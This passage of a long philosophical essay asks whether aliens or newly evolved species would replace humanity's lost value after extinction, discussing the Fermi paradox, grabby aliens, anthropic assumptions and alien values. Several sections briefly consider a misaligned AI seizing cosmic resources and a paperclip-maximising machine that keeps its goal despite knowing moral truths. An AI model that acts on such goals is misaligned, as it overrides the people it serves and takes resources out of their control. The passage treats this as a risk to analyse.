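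The argument is easy to overstate, though. On the modest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which ignores space travel, a loss equivalent to 2 × 10¹⁵ lives would remain even if others replaced 80% of the value. That is about 250,000 times the number of people now alive. For the loss of future lives to be smaller than the loss of present ones, the replaced share, c, would have to be above 0.999999. Parfit's ranking of the two wars therefore holds for almost any plausible degree of replacement. Replacement does change how preventing extinction compares with other ways of influencing the long-term future.

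The formula also leaves out interactions between civilisations, which might trade, fight or help one another. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if the universe already contains a great deal of suffering, future people might be able to relieve it, which would be a further reason to want humanity to survive.

### How many civilisations there might be

Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation able to spread among the stars could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe with modest energy and resources. If they are right, civilisations in distant galaxies could also take humanity's place, so c depends on them as well as on those in the Milky Way.

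In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the extraterrestrials were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one implies many civilisations, yet we have found no sign of any. People usually estimate their number with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long civilisations stay detectable.

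Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor when estimating how many civilisations exist. Their toy example has nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint for all nine, one star in a billion produces a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about a hundred, and the chance that it has none is around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

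The real factors are much less certain than this, especially the one for the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues represent our ignorance of how readily life begins by a distribution with a standard deviation of fifty orders of magnitude. In their model, the mean number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before accounting for any search for aliens, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

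How much the silence should raise these figures depends on how one interprets it. Finding nothing around a thousand nearby stars raises each figure by only about one percentage point. If civilisations that travel between stars would normally have settled our part of the galaxy by now, the absence of settlers raises the figures to 99.6% and 85%.

These probabilities don't translate directly into c. The Drake equation counts the civilisations that exist at one time, but one that arises two billion years from now could still settle space that humans had left empty. But much of the observable universe is so far away that nobody setting out from there now could ever get here. If we ignore later arrivals, c is at most the probability that someone else exists, which is between 15% and 61% on these figures.

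If the silence is due to civilisations nearly always destroying themselves, few others would take humanity's place, but humans would probably not get far either, so H would be small as well as c. Sandberg and colleagues think the silence is only very weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. Most of the uncertainty is about how life begins, so the silence mainly suggests that life is rare.

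### Expanding civilisations

The date at which humans appeared points to almost the opposite conclusion. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from a model Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. In this model, advanced life has to get through several hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With n = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

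About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets are habitable, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, which would make humans strangely early.

Hanson and colleagues explain this by a deadline. They suppose that some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand steadily, change how their space looks, and prevent life like us from appearing inside it. If these civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who sees an empty sky must have arisen before that happens. Hanson and colleagues estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we don't see any of these civilisations. A slow one would be visible long before it arrived, but a fast one would arrive soon after its light, so it would already occupy most of the places from which it could be seen. This suggests that they expand at more than half the speed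 of light.

The model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants might meet such a civilisation in 200 million to two billion years. Because these civilisations eventually fill all of space in the model, c would be close to 1 for any region humans left empty. It might be somewhat lower because the newcomers would arrive late, after stars had burned part of their fuel.

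Only civilisations that expand count towards c. A galaxy with a thousand species that never leave home has nearly as much unclaimed space as a galaxy with none. Hanson and colleagues think such quiet civilisations are probably rare as well. We should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if a quiet civilisation has less than about a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming grabby, which would be bad news for our own prospects of spreading.

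The argument from earliness depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, and n is 6, humans are in about the first tenth of arrivals, which is only mildly surprising and perhaps needs no explanation. The speed estimate also assumes that astronomers would have noticed an occupied region. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that expansion by machines might be hard to see. If so, an empty sky is weaker evidence that no such expansion has happened, and others might already occupy part of the region we think of as ours. That would reduce what humans could create there if they survived.

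### Why the estimates disagree

Sandberg and colleagues start from uncertainty about how life began and ask how many civilisations exist now. Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilisations arise and ask how often they must arise to fit what we see. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* starts with beliefs about the number of civilisations that are similar to the beliefs in Sandberg and colleagues' survey of the literature, and adds expansion. Its results depend largely on anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about what we should infer from the fact that we exist.

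The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of some relevant kind who actually exist. This favours hypotheses on which a civilisation like ours is typical. The self-indication assumption is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which favours hypotheses with more observers in our position. If one hypothesis implies a single civilisation like ours and another implies a thousand, self-indication multiplies the odds of the second by a thousand, while self-sampling doesn't favour it for that reason alone.

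Under self-indication, the Center on Long-Term Risk finds it almost certain that there are many grabby civilisations in the part of the universe our actions could ever affect, but under self-sampling it is about 85% confident that there are none. Hanson and colleagues implicitly relied on self-sampling too, yet found the universe crowded. The results differ because the Center allows for two explanations of why our early date might be typical. Grabby civilisations may cut off later arrivals, or long-lived stars may never have been suitable for advanced life, in which case there would have been few later arrivals anyway. Someone certain that those stars are suitable would also conclude from self-sampling that the universe is crowded.

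Riché's estimate is closer to c itself. Under what he calls the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, other civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity spreads through space. He estimates that they would recover at least 84% of the resources humans would have used. If they used them as well as humans would, the loss from extinction would be about a sixth of what it would be in an empty universe. With a more conservative model of how common civilisations are, the 84% falls to 64%. Riché thinks that, on current evidence, the effect reduces the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten.

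But the 84% assumes evidential decision theory, under which we should judge an action partly by what it would be evidence for. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of you on other planets, and your choice is evidence that they choose the same. A universe with many civilisations contains more of these copies, so your choice matters more there, and the calculation gives that possibility more weight than an ordinary forecast would.

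Suppose space is equally likely to be empty or crowded. If it is empty, there is one copy of you and c is 0. If it is crowded, there are nine copies and c is 1. The ordinary average of c is 0.5, but weighting by copies gives 0.9. Civilisations in a crowded universe each get less space, so one might also weight by how much space each copy's descendants would control. If that is a third as much as in the empty universe, the crowded case has a weight of 9 × ⅓, or 3, against 1 for the empty case, and the average of c is 0.75. Riché's 84% comes from weighting by both copies and space.

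Riché thinks the hypothesis may be mostly wrong under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. So two people could agree about all the astronomy and still disagree about whether to plan for a c of 0.84 or one below 0.5. Philosophers don't generally agree on which decision theory or which anthropic assumption is right, so it seems unwise to rely on c being close to 0 or 1. If A doesn't depend on c, only the average value of c matters, and someone who thinks 0 and 0.9 are equally likely should use 0.45.

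### Intelligence evolving again on Earth

Even if there are no aliens, descendants of apes, crows or octopuses might take humanity's place. In a 2023 discussion that Riché quotes, MacAskill says one could reasonably believe there is a 90% chance that another species capable of technology would evolve if *Homo sapiens* died out, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the solar systems humans would have settled. If the two were independent and the new species also went into space, the chance that nobody took humanity's place would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

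They are not independent, though, because if intelligence failed to evolve again on a planet that had already produced it, that would suggest it rarely evolves anywhere. In a reply to MacAskill, Ord said he thought we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, but that the alternative is plausible enough to be worth analysing.

There seems to be plenty of time for another species to take our place. Earth should stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, and complex cells and animals with brains already exist, so they would not need to evolve again. Ord estimates that the part of the universe we could reach shrinks by one part in five billion each year. A species that set out into space 100 million years after us would therefore lose only about 2% of it.

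Human intelligence evolved quickly once there were large-brained animals, but Carter's model shows why it might not do so again. On planets where every hard step is completed in time, each step takes about the same time on average, however hard it is. With six hard steps in a window of 5.4 billion years, the average is 5.4 ÷ 7, or about 0.8 billion years. A step that normally takes 100 billion years leaves the same kind of record as one that normally takes 100 trillion, because only planets that completed every step in time have observers to examine the record.

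If the last stage in the evolution of human intelligence was a hard step that takes 100 billion years on average, the chance of repeating it in the next 1.1 billion years is only about 1%. If it was an easy step that takes 50 million years on average, repetition is nearly certain. The 90% figure is therefore reasonable only for someone fairly confident that the last stage was easy. The chance of repetition also depends on what killed the humans. A virus adapted to people might not harm other apes, while a disaster that killed all large animals would undo much more of the evolution that led to humans.

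### Catastrophes that leave space open and catastrophes that fill it

A pandemic that killed everyone would not stop other civilisations from settling the region humans had left, but a lasting regime or a misaligned AI might settle it itself. Riché warns against treating such an AI as just another successor. An alien species at our stage would still have some chance of building AI that shared its better values. A misaligned AI comes from a species that has already failed to do this, so we should expect less of it.

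Let B be the value that the occupier creates. If it takes the whole region and permanently keeps everyone else out, the loss is H − B, compared with H − cA for extinction. Occupation is therefore worse in the long run whenever B is less than cA. In the example where H and A are both 1 and c is 0.8, the loss from extinction is 0.2. If B is 0, the loss from occupation is 1, five times as much. An occupier with a B of 0 might be a machine economy with no conscious beings, or a regime under which life is exactly neutral on balance.

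With these numbers, even a mediocre regime can do more long-term damage than extinction. Suppose the regime creates half as much value as a free humanity would have. In an empty universe this is far better than extinction, because it saves half of what extinction would destroy. But if other civilisations would have produced 0.8 times as much as a free humanity, the regime leaves the region worse off than if humans had died out. The comparison leaves out the harm of extinction to everyone alive, and it would reverse if A or c were low enough. With A at 1, the regime is better whenever c is below 0.5.

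Not every bad regime would occupy space. A dictatorship that banned space travel would leave everything beyond Earth open to others, and would affect c mainly by stopping another intelligent species from evolving here. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would be more like a pandemic. An expanding regime would also have to defend its territory, and newcomers might take it if attackers have the advantage in space. If the worthless occupier in the example kept others out of only half the region, the loss would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, still three times the loss from extinction.

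If c is high, efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war lose much of their long-term justification, though the case for saving people alive today is unaffected. Efforts to prevent lock-in and misaligned AI lose much less of theirs. Riché draws roughly this conclusion, assuming that other civilisations would do about as well as ours. As a fallback, he suggests that AI developers give early systems a preference against settling space and remove it once people can reliably correct those systems. If alignment then failed in other respects, space would at least stay open to other civilisations. But developers who had failed to give a system the right goals might well fail to give it this preference too.

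## Whether humans are likelier than aliens to reach decent values

If other civilisations would eventually settle the space that humans left empty, the long-term loss from human extinction depends on what they would do with it. The loss is H − c × A, where H is the value humans would create from the whole region, A is the value others would create from it, and c is the share others would take. If H is 1 and c is 0.8, the loss rises from 0.2 if aliens would do as well as humans to 0.92 if they would do only a tenth as well. Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so any estimate of A has to start from humans, other animals on Earth, or general ideas about evolution and reasoning.

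### Two standards of decency

Values might count as decent if they come close to what humans would endorse after long and careful reflection, or if they meet a standard that doesn't depend on any species, which moral realists believe exists. The human standard need not be selfish, because humans who reflected might want every creature that can feel, including aliens, to live well. They would then judge an alien civilisation by how its members' lives went. But this would still be a human wish, and aliens might not share it.

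A realist who thinks only happiness matters and an anti-realist who cares only about happiness would give any civilisation the same score, but they would disagree about how likely aliens are to score well. The realist can hope that aliens will work out that happiness matters, while the anti-realist has to hope that something in the aliens' history made them care about it.

Anyone who uses the human standard must also decide which humans it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an ideal he calls coherent extrapolated volition. It is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, so far as their wishes would then agree. His proposal starts by giving all humans equal weight.

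A reader of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, asked whether to judge futures by this ideal or by one's own values. One commenter recommended using one's own idea of the good, but expected both standards to give the same answer, because a person who reflected would want to take everyone else's wishes into account. That may be true of a generous person, but a zealot might still want everyone to share one faith after long reflection. Forethought doubts that even humans would agree after much more reflection. If they wouldn't, many human futures would look bad to any particular human, and the advantage of a human future over an alien one would go mainly to the humans whose values prevailed.

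### Why human descendants might have an advantage

The simplest argument for a human advantage assumes moral anti-realism, the view that a future is good only according to somebody's values. On that view, you should expect better futures from beings whose values resemble yours, and other humans are likelier than aliens to have such values. Lukas Finnveden made this point in 2019, and Riché quotes him in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. Finnveden added that he could not tell how strong the effect was, because goals might converge to some extent.

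Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion without claiming that humans are especially kind. They say we can only guess whether other civilisations would be more or less compassionate. But the values we would hold after reflection probably depend on human culture and brain structure, so they should overlap more with our descendants' values than with aliens'. Future agents will also have powerful tools for getting what they want, so a modest difference in values could lead to a large difference in what they build.

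Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile as well as complicated, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth if the minds in charge lacked just one part of what humans care about. In one of his examples, a mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might care about feelings but not about what they refer to, so it would constantly feel it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but have no experience of making them. He concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its values are inherited in detail from humans.

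Yudkowsky argues that even if boredom is useful, evolution need not produce it everywhere. He says a mind with a fixed goal needs to explore only until further searching stops being worthwhile, after which it does best by repeating the best thing it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because they evolved a crude drive that persists even when it no longer serves its original purpose.

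This argument is most convincing for an artificial mind that pursues one goal and has no rivals. It is less convincing for evolved aliens, who would start with many crude drives and might compete with one another for a long time. In the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's argument, one contributor rated an evolved alien species' chance of having something like pleasure and pain as high, human-like boredom as medium, and a sense of humour as low. For an AI that had improved itself from random code, the ratings were medium, low and low. If evolved minds tend to share some of our drives, the strength of the argument depends on how much of human value requires the rest. Lacking one drive may destroy most of that value if it depends on only a few drives, but may not if it depends on many.

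Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* illustrates how far apart evolved minds might be. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their children, who are conscious as they are eaten, and regard this as the centre of morality. The Super Happy People have abolished their own pain and are horrified that humans still let their children suffer. They propose to alter all three species so that each can live with the others. Both alien species are intelligent, cooperative and sincere, and neither is wicked by its own standards. The story shows how cooperation within a species could coexist with practices that humans would do almost anything to stop, though it is not evidence about how common such species are.

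A weakness of the argument from inheritance is that human descendants may not keep human values. Over a billion years, ordinary cultural change might make their values as different from ours as any alien's. Humanity's advantage would last only if reflection kept leading people from the same starting point to similar conclusions, or if something preserved the values, which might require some kind of lock-in.

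### Selection for expansion

The aliens who matter for A are those who settle space, and they may not be typical of intelligent species. Suppose half of all species are kind and half are ruthless, and that a ruthless species has a 90% chance of settling space while a kind one has a 10% chance. Nine out of ten species that settle space would then be ruthless, so judging them by the average species would overestimate how decent they are.

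The same selection would apply to humans, so it doesn't by itself give them an advantage. If we had no idea which kind of species we were, learning that humans had settled space should make us 90% confident that we were ruthless too. We would have reason to expect better of humans than of other settlers only if we had independent evidence that humans were kind. But in this example, a kind humanity would have only a one-in-ten chance of settling space, so kindness could make H smaller even if it meant more value per star.

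The selection may also be weak. Soares and Bensinger note that many different goals give a civilisation reason to expand. More stars are useful both for building monuments to oneself and for creating happy lives. If kind and ruthless species were equally common, and 80% of the kind ones and 90% of the ruthless ones settled space, only about 53% of the species that settled space would be ruthless.

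Selection also happens within each species. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a later part of his series, Riché considers the "shapers" of a space-faring civilisation, the agents who most influence what it becomes. He suggests that evolution, competition and a series of races in which the winner takes nearly everything limit what shapers can be like on any planet. If he is right, the values of the average human or alien matter less, because neither will be in charge. The people who led a human expansion might have values much closer to those of their alien counterparts than to those of most humans.

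It is unclear which values such races favour. The writer Brian Tomasik reported in 2015 that Simon Knutsson had suggested a species must stop fighting itself before it can settle space, so those that succeed may be more peaceful than humans are. Tomasik replied that a species might also prevent infighting through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to the group that doesn't extend to outsiders. Either would let it build starships but might leave it with less compassion than humans have now. The same could happen to humans, since a permanent world government could end war on Earth and spread its own values through space.

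### What evolution might repeat

There are some biological reasons to expect aliens to partly resemble us. Barkow (2014), in *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, argues that any species able to communicate between stars must be social and cooperative. Its technology would depend on knowledge that individuals passed on and added to over many generations, and solitary animals would be very unlikely to accumulate enough, however clever they were.

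Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, go further and argue that evolution tends to build new mental abilities out of old ones. Animals first evolve ways to find food and avoid danger. In social species, evolution adapts the same mechanisms for finding mates and allies, and later for handling abstract ideas. For example, people searching their memories for the names of animals exhaust one cluster, such as big cats, before moving on to another, much as a bee visits the flowers in one patch before flying to the next. Because food and other resources probably come in patches on any planet with life, Todd and Miller expect aliens to search in similar ways.

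This bears on Yudkowsky's example of boredom. A foraging animal does best to leave a patch when its return there falls below the average it could get elsewhere, after allowing for travel. Many species get close to this with a simple rule, such as leaving after a certain time without finding food. An urge to move on might therefore be common among evolved minds. But this urge responds to falling returns, so a species with only this urge might never tire of a pleasure that stayed equally intense.

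Disgust may also be widespread. Todd and Miller think that parasites will exist wherever life does, so intelligent aliens probably evolved some aversion to sources of infection. Humans also came to feel disgust at bad behaviour, including lying, cheating, stealing and killing. If the same happened elsewhere, many species might have strong feelings about cheats. That would give them something like a morality, but it wouldn't determine whom they counted as a victim, and humans have often been disgusted by harmless people.

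Barkow suggests that aliens' attitudes to outsiders could depend on how they became intelligent. If humans became intelligent partly through conflict between rival bands, that may explain why they divide so easily into friends and enemies. Aliens with a similar past might be suspicious of outsiders but still open to friendship. If their ancestors had instead competed mainly with another intelligent species, with each side killing off the slower members of the other, they might have evolved automatic hostility to every other intelligent species. Barkow calls such beings "obligate xenophobes" and says they would consider peace with aliens insane. They could be excellent parents and neighbours among themselves and still exterminate any other intelligent species they met.

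Care for the young may not be universal either. Barkow imagines a species whose young hatch alone, as many insects do, and start learning from others only later. Since no one would know which children were their own, no one could favour them, and hereditary inequality could not develop. The species might be fairer than humans in that respect, but it might also lack the tenderness that humans first feel for infants and then extend to others.

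Barkow's most relevant example of permanent misrule is a species that has long allowed only conformists to breed. After enough generations, its members would learn the approved behaviour almost automatically and find anything else unthinkable. Such a society would need hardly any police, and its values would change very slowly. It would have locked in those values through breeding, without advanced machines. Anyone who thought the values bad would consider the society a dystopia, even though its members sincerely wanted to live that way.

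Soares has suggested why concern for strangers might be uncommon. He thinks human concern spread beyond relatives because our ancestors depended on a wider group, could not calculate exactly how much each kind act would benefit them, and became powerful before natural selection could limit their sympathy to what was useful. A species that evolved more slowly, or calculated better, might care only about its relatives and trading partners. This is a guess about human prehistory, but it suggests that human concern for strangers is partly accidental.

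All this work concerns minds as evolution first produces them. Todd and Miller explicitly leave out what happens once a species begins to redesign itself or build artificial minds, which may well happen before it settles distant galaxies. Shared origins could still matter if the first generation to redesign itself chose according to its inherited values. If competition determined the redesign instead, knowing how aliens evolved would be little help in predicting A.

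### Whether humans should assume they are typical

We have observed only one civilisation, our own, so it may seem presumptuous to think that humans are special. Riché calls the idea that a human civilisation would create about as much value from given resources as other space-faring civilisations the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis. He gives two reasons it might be true. We may know so little about the far future that our forecasts for humans and for aliens are the same. Or the conditions for becoming space-faring may be so restrictive that only similar species meet them. He argues in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* that we would have to find humanity strongly abnormal before expecting it to create much more or less value than the others, because we can observe only present-day humans and are very bad at predicting what value their descendants will create.

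In the 2023 discussion, MacAskill suggested that aliens might well settle the space humans would have used. He also said one could reasonably believe that their civilisations would have similar value to ours.

Whether the argument from typicality works depends on the standard used to judge futures. If a hundred typical species each judged by their own reflected values, each would probably be right, by those values, to prefer a future run by its own descendants to one run by a randomly chosen rival. Being typical therefore doesn't make humans and aliens equal by human values. The argument works better for a measure that every species could apply in the same way, such as the amount of happiness a civilisation creates. If we expect humans to create a certain amount from each star and know nothing about other species, the same amount is a natural estimate for aliens.

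Even then, humans and aliens could turn out differently despite equal estimates. Some alien civilisations might be wonderful and others horrific, with an average that matched our forecast for ourselves. It is also unclear which group humans are supposed to be typical of. We are one of the intelligent species that have just developed advanced technology, but A depends only on those that go on to settle space.

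Riché collects seven arguments from earlier discussions, without endorsing them. They include the claims that humans are likelier to carry out human values, that goals may converge, and that human values may depend on our brains or on accidents of culture. Two others are that humans are probably biased towards valuing themselves and that they may be unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth. These two may be connected. Tomasik observes that humans value compassion highly, while a random other species probably values something else more. A species that prized courage might compare itself with the other animals on its planet and conclude that it was unusually brave. Valuing what humans value might be a mistake by a standard independent of any species, though it isn't one by the human standard.

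The other two arguments on Riché's list are about sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Humans have it, and some aliens may not. Human descendants may therefore be likelier to fill space with beings who can enjoy their lives. They may also be likelier to create beings who can suffer, and in a conflict an enemy might deliberately target what they care about. A civilisation without sentience would avoid both the best and the worst outcomes, so someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness could prefer unfamiliar aliens to humans. Anthony DiGiovanni, in a 2021 passage that Riché quotes, similarly argues that species that care about things most humans regard as neutral would create less of what we value but also less of what we consider bad. He doubts that they would create much less of what we consider bad, because he thinks suffering is simple to produce.

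### Moral truth and the motive to follow it

If there are moral truths, aliens might discover them by reasoning, and a human advantage based on inheritance would shrink. But some advantage could remain as long as there was some chance that our values were peculiar to us. Suppose that if reasoning leads every species to the same values, humans and aliens each have a 50% chance of a decent future, and that if it doesn't, humans still have a 50% chance but aliens have only 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that reasoning leads every species to the same values should give aliens a 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41% chance. That is still below the 50% for humans, because neither possibility favours aliens.

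But the size of the lead matters more than whether there is one. If a future that isn't decent is worth nothing, A is 82% of H in this example, and with c at 0.8 the loss from human extinction is about 34% of H. Someone certain that reasoning doesn't lead species to the same values would put A at 10% of H and the loss at 92%. So two people could agree that a human future is better and still disagree by a factor of almost three about how much value extinction would lose. The ranking could reverse only if aliens might do better than humans in some cases, perhaps because they reasoned more carefully or had fewer prejudices to overcome.

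Realism alone doesn't guarantee the 50% figure for aliens, because knowing a moral truth may not make anyone act on it. Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it learns that torture is wrong and considers whether to change its goal. It judges this choice, like every other, by how many paperclips will result. A machine that cared about torture would make fewer, so it keeps its goal. It has made no error about the facts or in its planning. It would treat a moral truth as another fact about the world, perhaps useful for predicting what humans will do.

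Soares makes the same point about us. He argues that if a value system were written in the stars, that alone would give us no reason to adopt it, just as we would have no reason to obey instructions that the wind happened to spell out in sand on another planet.

Moral internalists reject this picture because they think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. On this view, the paperclip machine has learned which acts humans call wrong but has never made a moral judgement of its own. Parfit's falling rock example also suggests that some reasons apply to anyone who understands them. But even if internalism is true, aliens might never make moral judgements in this sense. Internalists also usually allow that the motive can be weak, so greed or fear may override it.

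Human descendants could also learn moral truths, if there are any, and ignore them, just as many people today believe that factory farming is wrong and go on buying its products. A desire to be able to justify oneself to others might help both humans and aliens, and it seems likely to evolve in animals that live by cooperation. This desire can lead a creature from its own interests towards more general principles, but only if the creature cares about justifying itself to those it harms.

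### The human record

Slavery was legal in much of the world until the last few centuries, and tyrants have killed millions of their own subjects. DiGiovanni's reasons for pessimism about humans compared with aliens are the growth of factory farming, the genocides of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the work of the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, which indicates that humans show more proactive aggression (planned violence, such as an ambush) than any other primate.

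On the other side, DiGiovanni points out that humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to people more generally and, to some extent, to other animals. Almost every government now outlaws slavery. But the rest of the record still counts, because some of the worst practices grew while others improved. The society that abolished slavery also built factory farms, when it was richer and better informed than any before it.

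Humans have done terrible things on a large scale, but we can't tell whether they are worse than the average technological species without knowing what others have done. The closest substitute is to compare humans with other animals on Earth, which gives no clear answer. Tomasik thinks that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation in our place, and that chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a much less compassionate one. Planned violence may also be common among species that develop technology, since it uses the same foresight and teamwork as building a bridge. In that case human aggression would be ordinary for a technological species, even though it is unusual among primates.

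Moral progress is better evidence of a human advantage over aliens if it depended on unusual events. If all prosperous societies tend to widen their concern, aliens probably will too, and humans have no particular advantage. DiGiovanni cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work as a sign that impartial values are largely a product of particular cultures, but adds that those cultures may have come from economic conditions that would arise in many places. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery was less inevitable than it looks now. That would favour humans over an average alien species, but it would also mean that humans might not regain such values if civilisation collapsed and had to start again.

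DiGiovanni considers all such arguments speculative. He suggests that this much uncertainty is a reason to work on improving future lives, if there are any, instead of trying to raise or lower the probability of extinction.

### Soares and Bensinger's estimates

Soares and Bensinger give numerical estimates for some of these comparisons. They first define seven groups of possible futures for the part of the universe we could reach.

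| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with splendid human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty region, with plenty of conscious experience |
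| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

They then consider four scenarios. In the first, humans build a superintelligent AI and successfully direct it towards what they would ideally want. In the second, humans somehow never build one. In the third, a random alien species that has successfully directed its own superintelligence takes over our region. In the fourth, humans build a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The probabilities are Soares's own, and he calls them rough, unstable and off the cuff.

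Soares gives a 100% chance of utopia if humans have a well-directed superintelligence. Because this scenario assumes that humans have already solved every problem involved in getting what they would ideally want, the figure doesn't measure how likely they are to reach decent values. The scenario with aliens assumes a similar success on their side, so comparing the two shows fairly directly whose wishes Soares would rather see fulfilled.

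He gives humans without superintelligence a 50% chance of eventually being defeated by evolved aliens, a 30% chance of being defeated by an AI that aliens had failed to control, and a 20% chance of keeping their region. The split between the two kinds of defeat roughly matches his "wild" guess that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If humans did keep control, he thinks much would depend on whether groups could always leave and try new ways of living. Without that freedom, he sees a large chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state, such as a stable totalitarian regime.

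Soares expects most regions run by aliens to be somewhere between "pretty good" and "meh" by human standards, mainly because he doubts most aliens would be conscious. If his understanding of consciousness contains no huge mistake, he puts the odds that many advanced species are sentient, rather than few, at between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3. He gives about a one-in-four chance that it does contain such a mistake. He thinks cruel and sentient aliens are fairly rare, and he expects a random alien future to be much better than an empty universe. He gives the worst category a probability of about zero in all four scenarios.

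He expects a misaligned AI to produce a region with almost no value. He argues that evolution would have pushed aliens towards at least some goals that humans recognise, while present methods of building AI would not push AI towards such goals. He ranks humans with well-directed superintelligence first, then humans without it, then random aliens, then misaligned AI, with a large drop at each step. Of these comparisons, he is least confident that humans without superintelligence would do better than aliens.

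These numbers are personal judgements by people who share many assumptions with Yudkowsky, so they add little independent support to his argument. Much of the gap between humans and aliens comes from a theory of consciousness that Soares only sketches. Someone who thought any intelligent social animal would be conscious could accept the rest of his reasoning and put aliens much closer to humans. Riché gives no comparable figure for how well aliens would do. Riché's upper limit on the effect of other civilisations, a factor of ten, combines how much space they would take with how well they would use it.

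Soares concludes that humanity shouldn't destroy itself in the hope that aliens will do better. His ranking doesn't imply that every human future is better than an alien one. Suppose a free human future is worth 1, permanent human misrule is worth 0.05, and humans have a 20% chance of ending up under misrule if they survive. Survival is then worth 0.81 on average. Suppose also that aliens would create only 0.1 with the whole region, and would take 80% of it if humans went extinct. Extinction is then worth 0.08, which is about a tenth of the value of survival but more than the 0.05 from permanent human misrule that kept the aliens out of the whole region.

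## Whether variety is valuable in itself

So far, the comparison between human and alien futures has depended on how well each would use the same region of space. On the total view, only the amount of wellbeing matters. But if variety is valuable in itself, a future with more kinds of life can be better than another with the same amount of wellbeing. A permanent regime that made everyone alike would then destroy something valuable even if it kept them happy.

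### Angels and stones

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas rejected the argument that, since an angel is better than a stone, two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference* quotes his reason, that "two natures are better than one only". In his view, a universe becomes more perfect by containing more kinds of thing, not more individuals of one kind.

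This is a strong claim. Suppose that an angel on its own is worth 10 and a stone is worth 1. Added together, two angels are worth 20, and an angel and a stone are worth 11. Aquinas's ranking is right only if the second angel adds less than 1, so it must lose more than nine-tenths of its value because it is the second of its kind. Someone who thought that it added 8 would give variety some weight but still prefer two angels.

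Related ideas helped to explain why God would have made so many kinds of creature. According to the principle of plenitude, which Forethought traces to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz among others, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many forms of worthwhile life, not only the best. Such a God could create lesser creatures without giving up better ones. People have limited resources, so they also need to know how much wellbeing is worth giving up for variety.

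The philosopher Thomas Hurka (1983) developed a similar idea about numbers of people in *Value and population size*. He proposed that an extra person adds more value when there are few people than when there are many. His theory resembles the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large, and he argued that in many cases it gives more attractive results than either.

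For large populations, the compromise has the same problem as judging a world by its average welfare. Suppose a billion people live at a welfare level of 10, and another billion come into existence at level 2, with lives worth living and no effect on anyone else. Average welfare falls from 10 to 6. If extra numbers hardly count at that population size, the compromise implies that the world has become worse merely because more people have lives worth living. Hudson, in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, concluded from such cases that the compromise was no improvement on the older theories. Sider (1991), in *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?*, replied that some versions of it escape the objection.

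Hurka's principle also doesn't distinguish a billion nearly identical people from a billion very different ones if their welfare is the same. To capture Aquinas's idea, a theory has to count kinds as well as individuals.

### The space capsule and the cosmic genie

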